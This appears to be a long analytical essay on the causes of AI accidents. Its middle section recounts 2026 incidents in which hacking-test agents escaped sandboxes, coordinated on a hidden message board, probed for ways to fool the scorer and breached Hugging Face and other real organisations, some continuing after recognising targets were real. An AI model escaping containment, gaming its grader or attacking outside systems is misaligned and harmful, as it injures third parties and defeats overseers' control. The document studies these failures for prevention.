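An engineer may accept all of this and still not know what to do differently, because believing that competition causes accidents is not enough to decide which test to run. This kind of explanation can also fit opposite outcomes, since one can attribute an early release to competition and a delay to the company's fear for its reputation.

One answer is that legislators and insurers also help prevent accidents, and they need this kind of analysis to set fines and premiums. The analysis can also guide engineers. Courts can hold a vendor liable for a wrong dose only if somebody can trace the dose to the vendor's model, so an engineer gives the vendor more reason to be careful by making the hospital assistant record which version drafted each order and which laboratory results it had. The same engineer could also estimate how much each extra week of testing reduces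 the risk, a number missing from the delay example.

Researchers can make the claim about incentives specific enough to test. It predicts, for instance, that a company will delay a release longer for faults that hurt its paying customers than for equally serious faults that hurt strangers. Checking this would require internal release records, which companies seldom share. The Illinois audit reports may eventually help, though companies can redact them and the law covers few developers. Until someone makes such comparisons, the case for structural causes depends on plausible reasoning and a few histories, which can differ widely, as Waymo's caution shows.

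### How wide is "safety"?

Another objection is that "safety" loses its meaning if it includes every harm that AI might do to society. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural effects include monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. A field that covered all of these would lack a clear definition of a safe system, and its researchers might neglect rare disasters in favour of common and familiar harms.

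This is a good reason not to call every bad effect an accident, but it doesn't justify ignoring some of the victims. The healthcare model that underestimated the needs of Black patients did serious harm that nobody intended, so the harm was an accident in the ordinary sense, regardless of where the research on it was published. Deliberate persecution with face recognition is still misuse. Researchers can keep this distinction and still let the people affected help decide which accidents to look for and how many are too many.

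Giving each harm its own measure and limit, instead of using one safety score, can keep different harms from being blurred together. A fixed budget would still force a choice, because money spent on finding unequal error rates can't be spent on testing whether a model can escape control. Lazar and Nelson ask who should make that choice.

A narrow definition can also leave out serious harms. The Illinois law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. If an AI assistant's wrong doses killed a thousand patients one at a time, in different hospitals and with a nurse's approval each time, the deaths would not meet this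 definition.

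## What the AI accidents of 2026 show about causes

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. Nobody intended the break-ins, so they were accidents. The companies published unusually detailed accounts of them, which researchers can use to investigate whether the accidents began in the model, in the organisation that ran it, or in both.

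### What each view predicts

Each view of AI accidents leads one to expect different findings.

- If accidents start in the model, investigators should be able to trace the behaviour to training, and a differently trained model should behave better in the same situation.
- If the weak point is human supervision, someone should have seen what the system was doing and misjudged it.
- System safety predicts a mismatch between parts that each looked acceptable alone.
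- Organisation research predicts early warnings that reached some of the staff but did not lead anyone with authority to act.
- If incentives are to blame, competing companies should have similar accidents, and precautions should be weakest where outsiders bear the cost.

One accident could support all five predictions. For example, a missed warning supports the organisational view without counting against the engineering one. Researchers could therefore also ask which single change would have prevented each accident.

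### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software weakness. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

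The agents found flaws in a server that supplied them with software. They used the server to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, where they found leaked passwords. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

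There is good evidence that training contributed. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the records of one training run, it found that agents increasingly probed parts of the computer outside their task, and earned rewards when this worked. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site gave it no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. More serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became much more common during training.

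Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack joined in anyway. Confusion about what they were allowed to do therefore does not fully explain their behaviour.

All this fits the engineering view, but the model learned some of its bad habits from faulty training tasks. OpenAI did not mean to set impossible tasks, and it says that misconfigurations and the size of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. Even so, someone had to decide how thoroughly to check the tasks.

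The test had the same fault. Of the ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. Impossibility may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

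The two reports disagree about what the agents were trying to do. According to OpenAI, the agents wanted to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task, but they assumed that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers. If Wijk and colleagues are right, guarding the solutions better would have done little to stop the attack.

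### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised. Around 26 May, when agents first used the software server to reach the internet, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

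OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point, or did not see its significance. Organisation research predicts this. The case is also a much better example of structural secrecy than the resignations Barkett and colleagues cited, because one part of the company had the information in May and the people in charge of the response still lacked it in July.

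It is weaker evidence for the normalisation of deviance. Staff responded to the discovery on 5 July by taking the server offline, cancelling the agents' passwords and reporting the flaw to the company that makes the software. The decision on 27 June looks more like accepted deviance, but OpenAI does not explain that decision. The on-call staff may have grown used to odd behaviour, lacked the authority to stop an expensive test, or reasonably expected the sandbox to hold.

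Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were affected. On 19 July a separate alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents, and on 20 July they told Hugging Face that those agents were probably responsible.

### A repair that did not last

OpenAI had tried one remedy before the attack. On 5 and 6 July it removed a password that many agents shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the server. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

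OpenAI fixed one set of security holes but kept the same research model on the same impossible tasks, and agents soon found other holes. This is the closest the episode comes to an experiment. It shows that fixing each known flaw was not enough, though better security might still have contained the agents.

The failed repair also weakens the simplest organisational explanation, that the on-call staff should have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI paused some tests a week later, and the attack came after it restarted them. An earlier pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to learn why the agents kept trying to get out. That person would have needed an understanding of how the model was trained and the authority to keep the tests paused until they had an answer.

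### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into three real organisations. The contractor Irregular ran the test environments. In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and the model had no internet access. The model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

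System safety analysts look for this kind of mismatch. The prompt would have been accurate if the network had been closed, and correcting it would have made the network less dangerous. Neither company had checked that the prompt matched the network.

The three models that got out did not all behave alike:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, found a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and it carried on.
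- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Its written reasoning had said that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

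The models behaved differently, which suggests that the open connection was not the whole explanation. However, they also had different tasks and encountered different targets, which may account for the difference, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

Anthropic seems to have changed its diagnosis of the incidents. On 30 July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

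Another incident helps explain the second judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain what it did.

The earliest of the three breaches happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until late July. Its ordinary monitoring had missed the breach, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Once Anthropic began looking, it stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and notified the victims four days later.

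Notification can be slow even after discovery. In another case, unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal in June was not discovered until August, and the Australian government heard about it only on 10 September. These dates show separate delays in discovery and notification, and people can't change a stolen password until they know about the theft. The dates don't show whether a model or an organisation caused the access.

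Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests. The incentives view predicts similar accidents at competing companies, but a shared technical mistake could also explain them. Companies switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability, and several may have misjudged how well a sandbox would contain it in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic do not say in their reports whether a launch date or a tight budget affected how carefully anyone checked the tests, so there is much less evidence for incentives as a cause than for training, configuration or missed warnings.

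### Which single change would have been enough?

Lawyers ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. The same question can be put to each proposed remedy.

| Accident | Single change | Would it have prevented the accident? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Train the model not to probe outside its task | Probably | Probing increased during training, which rewarded it |
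| Hugging Face | Use the instructions and software that customers get | Probably | In OpenAI's later tests, this could cut attempts to compromise other systems more than 100-fold |
| Hugging Face | Remove the impossible tasks | Probably | These were most of the tasks discussed on the message board |
| Hugging Face | Monitor the agents' reasoning | Probably, if staff acted on the alarm | OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted staff over a day earlier |
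| Hugging Face | Stop the test on 27 June | Not by itself | Agents got out again after the July pause |
| Anthropic's breaches | Check that the network was closed | Yes | The models went out through an open connection |
| Anthropic's breaches | Tell the model which systems were off limits | Probably | Anthropic thinks it would then probably not have gone online |
| Anthropic's breaches | Use a model that stops once it sees a target is real | Only partly | The research model stopped, but after it had broken in |

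Most of these answers are estimates, and several come from the company that had the accident. The 100-fold reduction, for instance, is a preliminary result from tests OpenAI designed afterwards. The reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, because a few may still try to break out. In the real attack, a single agent found the first working Hugging Face passwords and posted them for all the others.

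Several answers can be right at once because an accident may need several conditions together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents try to get out, a 20% chance that the barriers fail if they do, and a 50% chance that nobody then stops them in time. The chance of an accident is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

or 5%. Reducing any one of the three to zero would prevent every accident, so one could truthfully say that the model was responsible for 100% of the risk, the barriers for another 100% and the staff for another. The shares add up to 300%. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of the blame belongs to the model and what percentage to the organisation.

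It makes more sense to compare remedies by their cost, their reliability and the number of other accidents they would prevent. For Anthropic, checking the network would have been by far the cheapest remedy. But that would not have helped in the British test, where the model was supposed to have internet access. A model that reliably stayed within the limits of its task would have helped in both cases, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

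The test works only for changes specific enough to check. "A better safety culture" would have prevented every accident in the table if it is taken to include closed networks, tasks that can be completed and alert staff. "A better aligned model" is vague in the same way. A company can't work out what to do from either phrase, but it can follow a rule about who may restart a test.

### What the companies changed

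Both companies responded with technical and organisational changes. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It is isolating its test environments more strictly, training its models against unauthorised actions, and extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some AI training for two weeks in August, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

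One of OpenAI's new rules addresses what went wrong on 27 June. If the staff on duty cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm from a monitor is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened before the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI also plans to set out who can decide to stop an activity, who must take part in the response and who approves a restart. Better training methods could not have resolved these questions about authority.

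Anthropic has moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work and introduced new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It has also developed a new technical test from the accident, which arose from a misunderstanding between two companies. Before a release, Anthropic now gives its models a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution, to see what they do. The test may not stay useful for long, since a model could learn to recognise this exercise and still misbehave in a real situation.

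These changes are evidence of what the companies believe went wrong, and neither company treated the model or the organisation as the only cause. It is not yet clear whether the changes work. Even a strict rule about pausing may weaken if the monitors raise many false alarms and each one interrupts an expensive training run.

### Who investigated

Independent evidence covers some of these causes much better than others. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment and read transcripts that OpenAI said it had not redacted. But OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions with them in advance. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the company's safeguards and its own investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and it cut some details of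 how it had trained and used the research model.

As a result, outsiders have checked what the agents did in July, but only OpenAI has described the training in May and the decision on 27 June. If the published evidence about the agents is more detailed than the evidence about the managers, that may be because of what the investigators were allowed to examine.

The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

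According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go deeper and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the root causes. A crash investigator would also want to interview the on-call staff, just as federal investigators looked into the supervision of Uber's test drivers. The interviews would cover what the staff thought the message board was, whom they could have woken up, and what would have happened to them if they had stopped the test unnecessarily. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

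This evidence covers only accidents that companies discovered and disclosed. Anthropic found its breaches only because it looked for them, and other companies may have had similar ones without knowing it.

### What incident databases can add

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many sources, so they can show patterns that a few detailed investigations cannot. But they lose much of the detail. For example, a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on Anthropic's breaches titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Its AI-generated summary correctly attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. However, a researcher who counted causes from such summaries would record a configuration error and miss that a model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

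*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this kind, took 1,143 of its 1,331 cases from the same database. It covers public reports of incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. For each incident, the researchers coded one kind of harm to society and one primary failure, meaning the one closest to the harm. They also coded one kind of harm to the individual where the report gave enough detail.

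| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment failure | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy or data handling | 59 | 4% |

Harm to dignity and identity was the most common harm to individuals (475 incidents), followed by psychological harm (409). A third of all incidents involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation.

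The table supports the social-science approach less strongly than it first appears to, because many of the incidents were not accidents. Removing the misuse category does not leave only accidents. Jiao and colleagues put only 100 of the 447 incidents of sexualisation or exploitation under malicious use. They put 138 under "violation of contextual norms", the largest single code in the study, which they count as a deployment failure. Some of those 138 probably involved deliberate harm too.

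That code also nearly describes the harm itself. Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as primarily a violation of norms, not a defect of the model. Yet either a model that refused to discuss those topics with children or a decision to keep the chatbot away from children would have prevented the harm.

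The opposite happens in another of Jiao and colleagues' examples. An AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They code this as a failure of the model's reliability, but they also point out that the error was ordinary and that the severity came from a procedure that did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed police responded.

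The coders also disagreed fairly often. Their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, which is below the usual threshold of 0.8 for firm conclusions. They had most trouble telling violations of norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair shares a row in the table, so the row totals may be more reliable than the individual codes.

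Jiao and colleagues say that they found associations, not causes. They counted which failures and harms appeared in the same reports, but did not test whether the harms would have happened without the failures. Their conclusion that harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical" is therefore stronger than their data support. News reports also cover sudden, shocking events more than slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot, and one product can generate many reports.

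A database of this kind is useful for finding harms that developers have not thought to test for. But like the case studies of disasters, it has no comparison group, so it cannot show that organisational failures cause more accidents than faulty models do.

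## Whether combining the methods works, and what collaboration requires

OpenAI and Anthropic changed both their technology and their procedures after the accidents of 2026. This suggests that the accidents had both technical and procedural causes, but not that a team of engineers and social scientists would have prevented them. Researchers have described several such collaborations, but have rarely compared one with engineers working alone.

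### Five ways to work together

Engineers and social scientists can combine their work in at least five ways.

| Form of work | What engineers do | What social scientists do |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments for engineers | Build the system and say what they need to know about its users | Design the experiment, recruit people and analyse their behaviour |
| Challenging a safety case | Write the argument that the system is safe | Look for claims about people and organisations that the evidence does not support |
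| Joint hazard analysis | Explain what the software can do and how it might fail | Find out how people use it, who decides what and which warnings get lost |
| Fieldwork inside a company | Let a fieldworker watch, and explain the work | Spend months comparing what staff do with what the procedures require |
| Joint accident investigation | Reconstruct what the system did from its records | Interview staff and trace who knew what, and when |

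These arrangements differ in who chooses the research question. When social scientists run an experiment for engineers, the engineers choose it. A psychologist could then test which of two screens better helps nurses catch wrong doses, even though the main problem is that nurses don't have time to read either one. A fieldworker could notice the lack of time but couldn't determine which screen works better.

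Researchers can also sometimes combine methods without collaborating across fields. *Studying People to Study AI* uses a survey and interviews, and all its authors are academics in computer and information science with experience in research on people. To be worthwhile, a collaboration therefore has to offer more than an engineer could learn from a good course on interviewing.

### Experiments and critics

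Experiments on human supervision have produced the most evidence so far. The debate trials, for instance, tested whether people judge better after hearing two opposing AI systems than after hearing one adviser. But these trials compared methods of supervision, so they cannot show whether having a psychologist on the team improved the research.

Bo and colleagues cite explainable AI as a field where such experiments came late. Researchers in that field built tools that show people why a model gave its answer, assuming that this would help people work with the model. Later studies found that explanations can make people rely on a model too much and make worse decisions. Bo and colleagues fear that AI safety researchers will repeat the mistake on a larger scale by investing in technical remedies before anyone has studied how the harm affects people.

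A critic instead looks for weak points in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the hospital's AI assistant might include the claim that a nurse checks every order. An engineer could confirm that the software blocks any order the nurse has not approved, while a sociologist would ask how many orders she approves in an hour and what her manager says when she falls behind.

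In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Edgar Jatho and colleagues apply system safety to machine learning. They argue that harm often comes from how developers' choices interact with the context in which people use a model, rather than directly from poor development or low performance. A critic who knows that context might therefore notice a weakness that tests of the software would miss. This is a reason to try such critics, but it isn't evidence that they make systems safer.

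The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that assigned devil's advocates have only a limited effect, so appointing a critic may not achieve much. A sociologist could have as little effect if everyone knows that her contract requires her to object. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually criticise without being asked. This fits Nemeth's finding better than having people take turns as devil's advocate, though nobody has shown that AI companies with more curmudgeons have fewer accidents.

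### Analysing hazards together

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning in their work. They asked for reactions to STPA, which analyses whole systems, and to an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis. Analysts using the older method list the ways each part could fail, score each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiply the scores to set priorities.

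The researchers concluded that both methods could give this work a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. Martelaro and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight participants and reached a more negative conclusion, that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

Both conclusions rest on little experience of the methods. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people, none of whom had expertise in safety engineering and only two of whom were engineers by job title. The interviewees heard a five-minute introduction to each method, with a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and discussed it for about ten minutes. None of them carried out an analysis, so the study can show whether people found the methods appealing, but not whether using them uncovers hazards.

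Rismani, Dobbe and Moon went further in *From Silos to Systems* by analysing three real systems with STPA. One predicts sepsis in premature babies in the Netherlands, another adjusts insulin doses for diabetic patients in Canada, and the third is a group of products that generate images artists use to plan videos. For the sepsis system, the lead author had one preliminary meeting with the developers and otherwise relied mainly on a published paper. The insulin analysis drew on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the image generator analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

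Some of the findings needed both technical and organisational knowledge. If a hospital requires its doctors to use the sepsis warnings, the software partly controls the doctors, although its designers think of it as an aid. The people who train image generators often use data that another group collected earlier, and have no regular way to tell that group about problems. The analysis also covered dangers that arise when developers retrain a model or people use it for new purposes, so that the existing safeguards no longer fit.

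The researchers checked their hazards against other publications and with experts, but no second team analysed the same systems using another method, so there is no way to tell how many of the hazards a few good engineers would have found without STPA or the interviews. The amount of contact with developers varied, but the three technologies were too different for a fair test of whether closer collaboration finds more hazards.

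Much of this evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Rismani, Jatho and Kroll worked together on the interview study and on an early case study. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) used that case study to extend system safety to social and ethical harms. Rismani is also one of Bo's co-authors. These researchers know the methods well, but similar results from people with less stake in the methods would be reassuring.

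### Fieldwork and investigations

The newest evidence for fieldwork is *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), which followed a public-sector machine-learning project for 15 months and found that nobody had written down the system's requirements. An auditor who read only the documents would have missed them. Carlucci and colleagues had the same difficulty when they analysed AI companies from published policies.

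The study covered one project in a public body, and a company that trains advanced models may work differently. Such a company has more money, more competitors and more reasons to keep a fieldworker out. The study shows what a patient observer can learn, but it doesn't measure how often the unwritten requirements concern safety.

Joint investigation has a long record outside AI. After the Uber crash, American transport investigators looked at both the software and the supervision of drivers. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was narrower because it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response.

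A mixed team could have used each kind of evidence to improve the other. An interviewer could have used the software's records to see which alarms the on-call staff received on 27 June and decide what to ask them. If the staff said they had seen dozens of similar alarms that week, an engineer could have checked whether this was true.

Kroll and colleagues claim that understanding accidents at the level of the system lets people recommend changes at that level, citing research by Delfos and colleagues (2024) on machine learning in the public sector. The claim is plausible, but somebody still has to carry out the recommendations.

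### What came of four collaborations

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati led the workshop, and several OpenAI researchers helped organise it. The group continued to meet regularly afterwards.

The announcement came at the start of the collaboration, so it reports plans but no results. Experiments on human judgement followed, but university researchers ran many of them, and it is hard to tell how much the Stanford meetings contributed. The clearest product is the research question, which people were still investigating in 2026.

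The US National Academies brought together a wider range of people for a series of workshops on human and organisational factors in AI risk. *Safety in Context* (2025) records a June 2024 session with speakers from engineering, medicine, management and psychology. The organisational psychologist Tara Behrend described an AI surgical training system that recorded students' mistakes. The students were so afraid of making mistakes that they behaved unnaturally, which made the training less effective. Cristina Banks, of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding workers for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any.

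An engineer designing a monitoring system could use both examples. But the workshop was a discussion and did not test anything. One speaker praised the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for involving experts in social psychology and computational science when it developed its process for managing AI risk, but gave no evidence that the process had prevented any harm.

The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) brings technical and social researchers together. Bo and colleagues' interviewees liked the idea but were less happy with the result. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought that the attempts at building bridges "didn't quite work this year", though these are the opinions of a few people. The conference did help Bo and colleagues find researchers from several disciplines for their survey.

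The evidence so far on the UK's AI Security Institute concerns its funding and is mixed. Bo and colleagues think the technical description of its Alignment Project discourages proposals to study people, but Voudouris and colleagues meant to advertise the institute's funding to several other disciplines. It is not yet clear whether the funding will lead to better research.

### What collaborators need

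People from different disciplines can use the same word but study different things. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that sociologists tend to think about harm and engineers about failure. In the hospital, a sociologist might report that patients with sparse medical records get worse care, and an engineer might reply that the assistant has met its specification. They can work on a shared question if they agree on a loss to prevent, such as injury to a patient from a wrong dose. They may still prefer different remedies. In the interviews, engineers often favoured retraining and filters, while ethicists and social scientists favoured changes to policy, design or education.

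Social scientists also need access to the relevant people and records. Bo and colleagues suggest partnerships in which universities and companies plan research together. Non-profit organisations could arrange for academics to use a company's data under independent ethical oversight, which would protect the research from commercial influence. This might work well for records of how customers use a model, but it would help less with studying a release meeting, which a fieldworker has to attend.

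Access achieves little if nobody has to respond to the findings, so whoever finds a serious problem needs to be able to get a decision about it. Some companies in Rismani and colleagues' study let product teams choose whether to use an ethics review, and an ethics analyst pointed out that the people who assess a component may have no power to change it. Technical staff can lack power too. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a mixed team in which the data scientists had less authority than their colleagues and had to compromise on methods they thought important.

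Authority can conflict with independence. Ethicists and social scientists often work outside product teams, so nobody judges them by whether a product launches on time. They can more easily deliver bad news, but must then persuade a team whose bonuses may depend on the launch. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior positions for safety staff, which could give them influence without putting them under the product manager. A company could also require a written answer to every serious finding before release.

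Finally, other researchers need to be able to read the result. But companies have legitimate secrets, and details of an attack can help the next attacker. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. A named committee would publicly record what it had withheld and when it would reconsider. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to give its reasons for cutting each kind of detail from the report on its agents, and a date for reconsidering.

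### Human-washing

Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for research that includes people superficially in order to look valid. For example, a vendor could ask a dozen of its own employees with nursing degrees to approve the assistant's drafts in a quiet office, then advertise that clinicians had tested it. The study would reveal almost nothing about how the assistant would work on a busy ward. A buyer could detect this by asking the vendor which result would have delayed the launch.

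Making human studies compulsory could encourage researchers to do them, but Bo and colleagues worry that conferences will turn them into a checklist item before researchers know how to do them well. Kroll and colleagues similarly criticize audits and documentation that companies adopt without considering how they lead to safer results. A rule that every safety team must include a sociologist could also become a formality.

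Navaie tries to design rules that are harder to satisfy with empty gestures. His code has eight principles, including publishing failed experiments, stating what remains uncertain and having an independent team try to refute any major safety claim. The rules get stricter as the stakes rise. An early idea needs little more than a clear label that it is conjecture, while a claim used to justify deployment has to meet almost all the requirements. Conferences and funders would choose claims at random for independent checking, so that nobody could steer the checkers away from a weak one.

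Navaie's evidence that the field needs more checking is suggestive but limited. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which he assessed alone, none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as about 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. In another exercise, two people scored three papers against the code and mostly agreed, which shows that the scoring is workable but not that high-scoring papers are more often right. Navaie says that nobody has yet validated the code.

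The code also requires less collaboration than it first appears to. Navaie's eighth principle calls for devil's advocates, audits by people from other disciplines and clear labelling of conjecture. But in the summary of his scoring guide, full marks on that principle depend on explaining what decisions the research can support, so a paper could apparently get them without anyone from another discipline having read it. Nemeth's finding is a further reason to doubt that devil's advocates would help. The independent attempts at refutation that Navaie calls for look much more promising, because the people making them can publish what they find.

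### Cost, speed and standards of evidence

A manager who accepts all this may still object to the cost. Another product manager interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said that people with the right expertise are usually not on the team, so it takes time and money to find them, explain the project and get their help. Recruiting participants can be just as difficult. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues had to recruit several times because fraudsters kept volunteering for the study.

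Navaie's suggestion to match the effort to the stakes answers part of this objection. For example, a hospital does not need a sociologist to help choose a tool that tidies up meeting notes. Software may also reduce the work of hazard analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts, which could leave analysts more time to talk to the people who build and use a system. Those conversations are much harder to automate.

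A company that pays for hostile checks of its own claims also falls behind competitors that don't. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require the checks from everyone, and funders to reserve perhaps 5–10% of their safety budgets for them. Funders could set aside money for fieldwork in the same way.

Speed is a bigger problem for some methods than for others. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* took 15 months of observation, while Rismani and colleagues completed 30 interviews in one summer. Neither would help a company that has to decide next week whether to release a model. But some findings should outlast the model. If nurses stop reading drafts when they have too many patients, they will probably still do so after the next update. A hospital could therefore study this before it has a product to approve.

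Disagreement about evidence is harder to settle, because each side has a fair complaint. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that people in the field are obsessed with single scores that mean very little. A governance researcher dismissed existing randomised trials of people using AI as badly designed. Many engineers see little point in a study of ten people, but another interviewee insisted that asking ten people careful questions can teach you a lot.

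Simple probability shows when each side is right. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that a random group of n users includes at least one of them is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one affected nurse if a problem affects 20% of nurses, but less than a 10% chance if it affects 1%. Even then, the interviews reveal the problem only if an affected nurse mentions it. Ten interviews can reveal a common problem that nobody had thought to measure, but they cannot show how common it is or rule out a rare one. Engineers can use the interviews to decide which problems to count.

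Rules for checking findings also need to allow for this difference. A second team can rerun a benchmark, but it can't repeat 15 months in the same office with the same people. Fieldworkers also usually can't publish notes that would identify the staff. Letting approved outsiders read the notes, one of Navaie's levels of disclosure, would at least let them check whether the notes support the conclusions.

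### A trial of mixed teams

Navaie proposes testing his code by having one group of projects adopt it and comparing them with a control group, using a plan published in advance. Researchers could test mixed teams in a similar way. Joint hazard analysis is the easiest kind of collaboration to start with, because two teams can analyse the same system separately.

1. The researchers recruit engineers and social scientists, and randomly assign the engineers to teams of four. Half the teams have four engineers, and half have two engineers and two social scientists. Everyone gets the same training in STPA.
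2. The teams analyse 12 AI systems that are about to go into use, such as hospital assistants and coding agents. Three teams of each kind work on each system for two weeks, with the same documents and the same access to staff.
3. Each team submits the 20 hazards it considers most important, and says what an observer would see if each one occurred. An independent office seals the lists.
4. For the next year, investigators who do not know which team named which hazard look for evidence of it. They count a hazard as confirmed if the dangerous state occurred, even if nobody was hurt.

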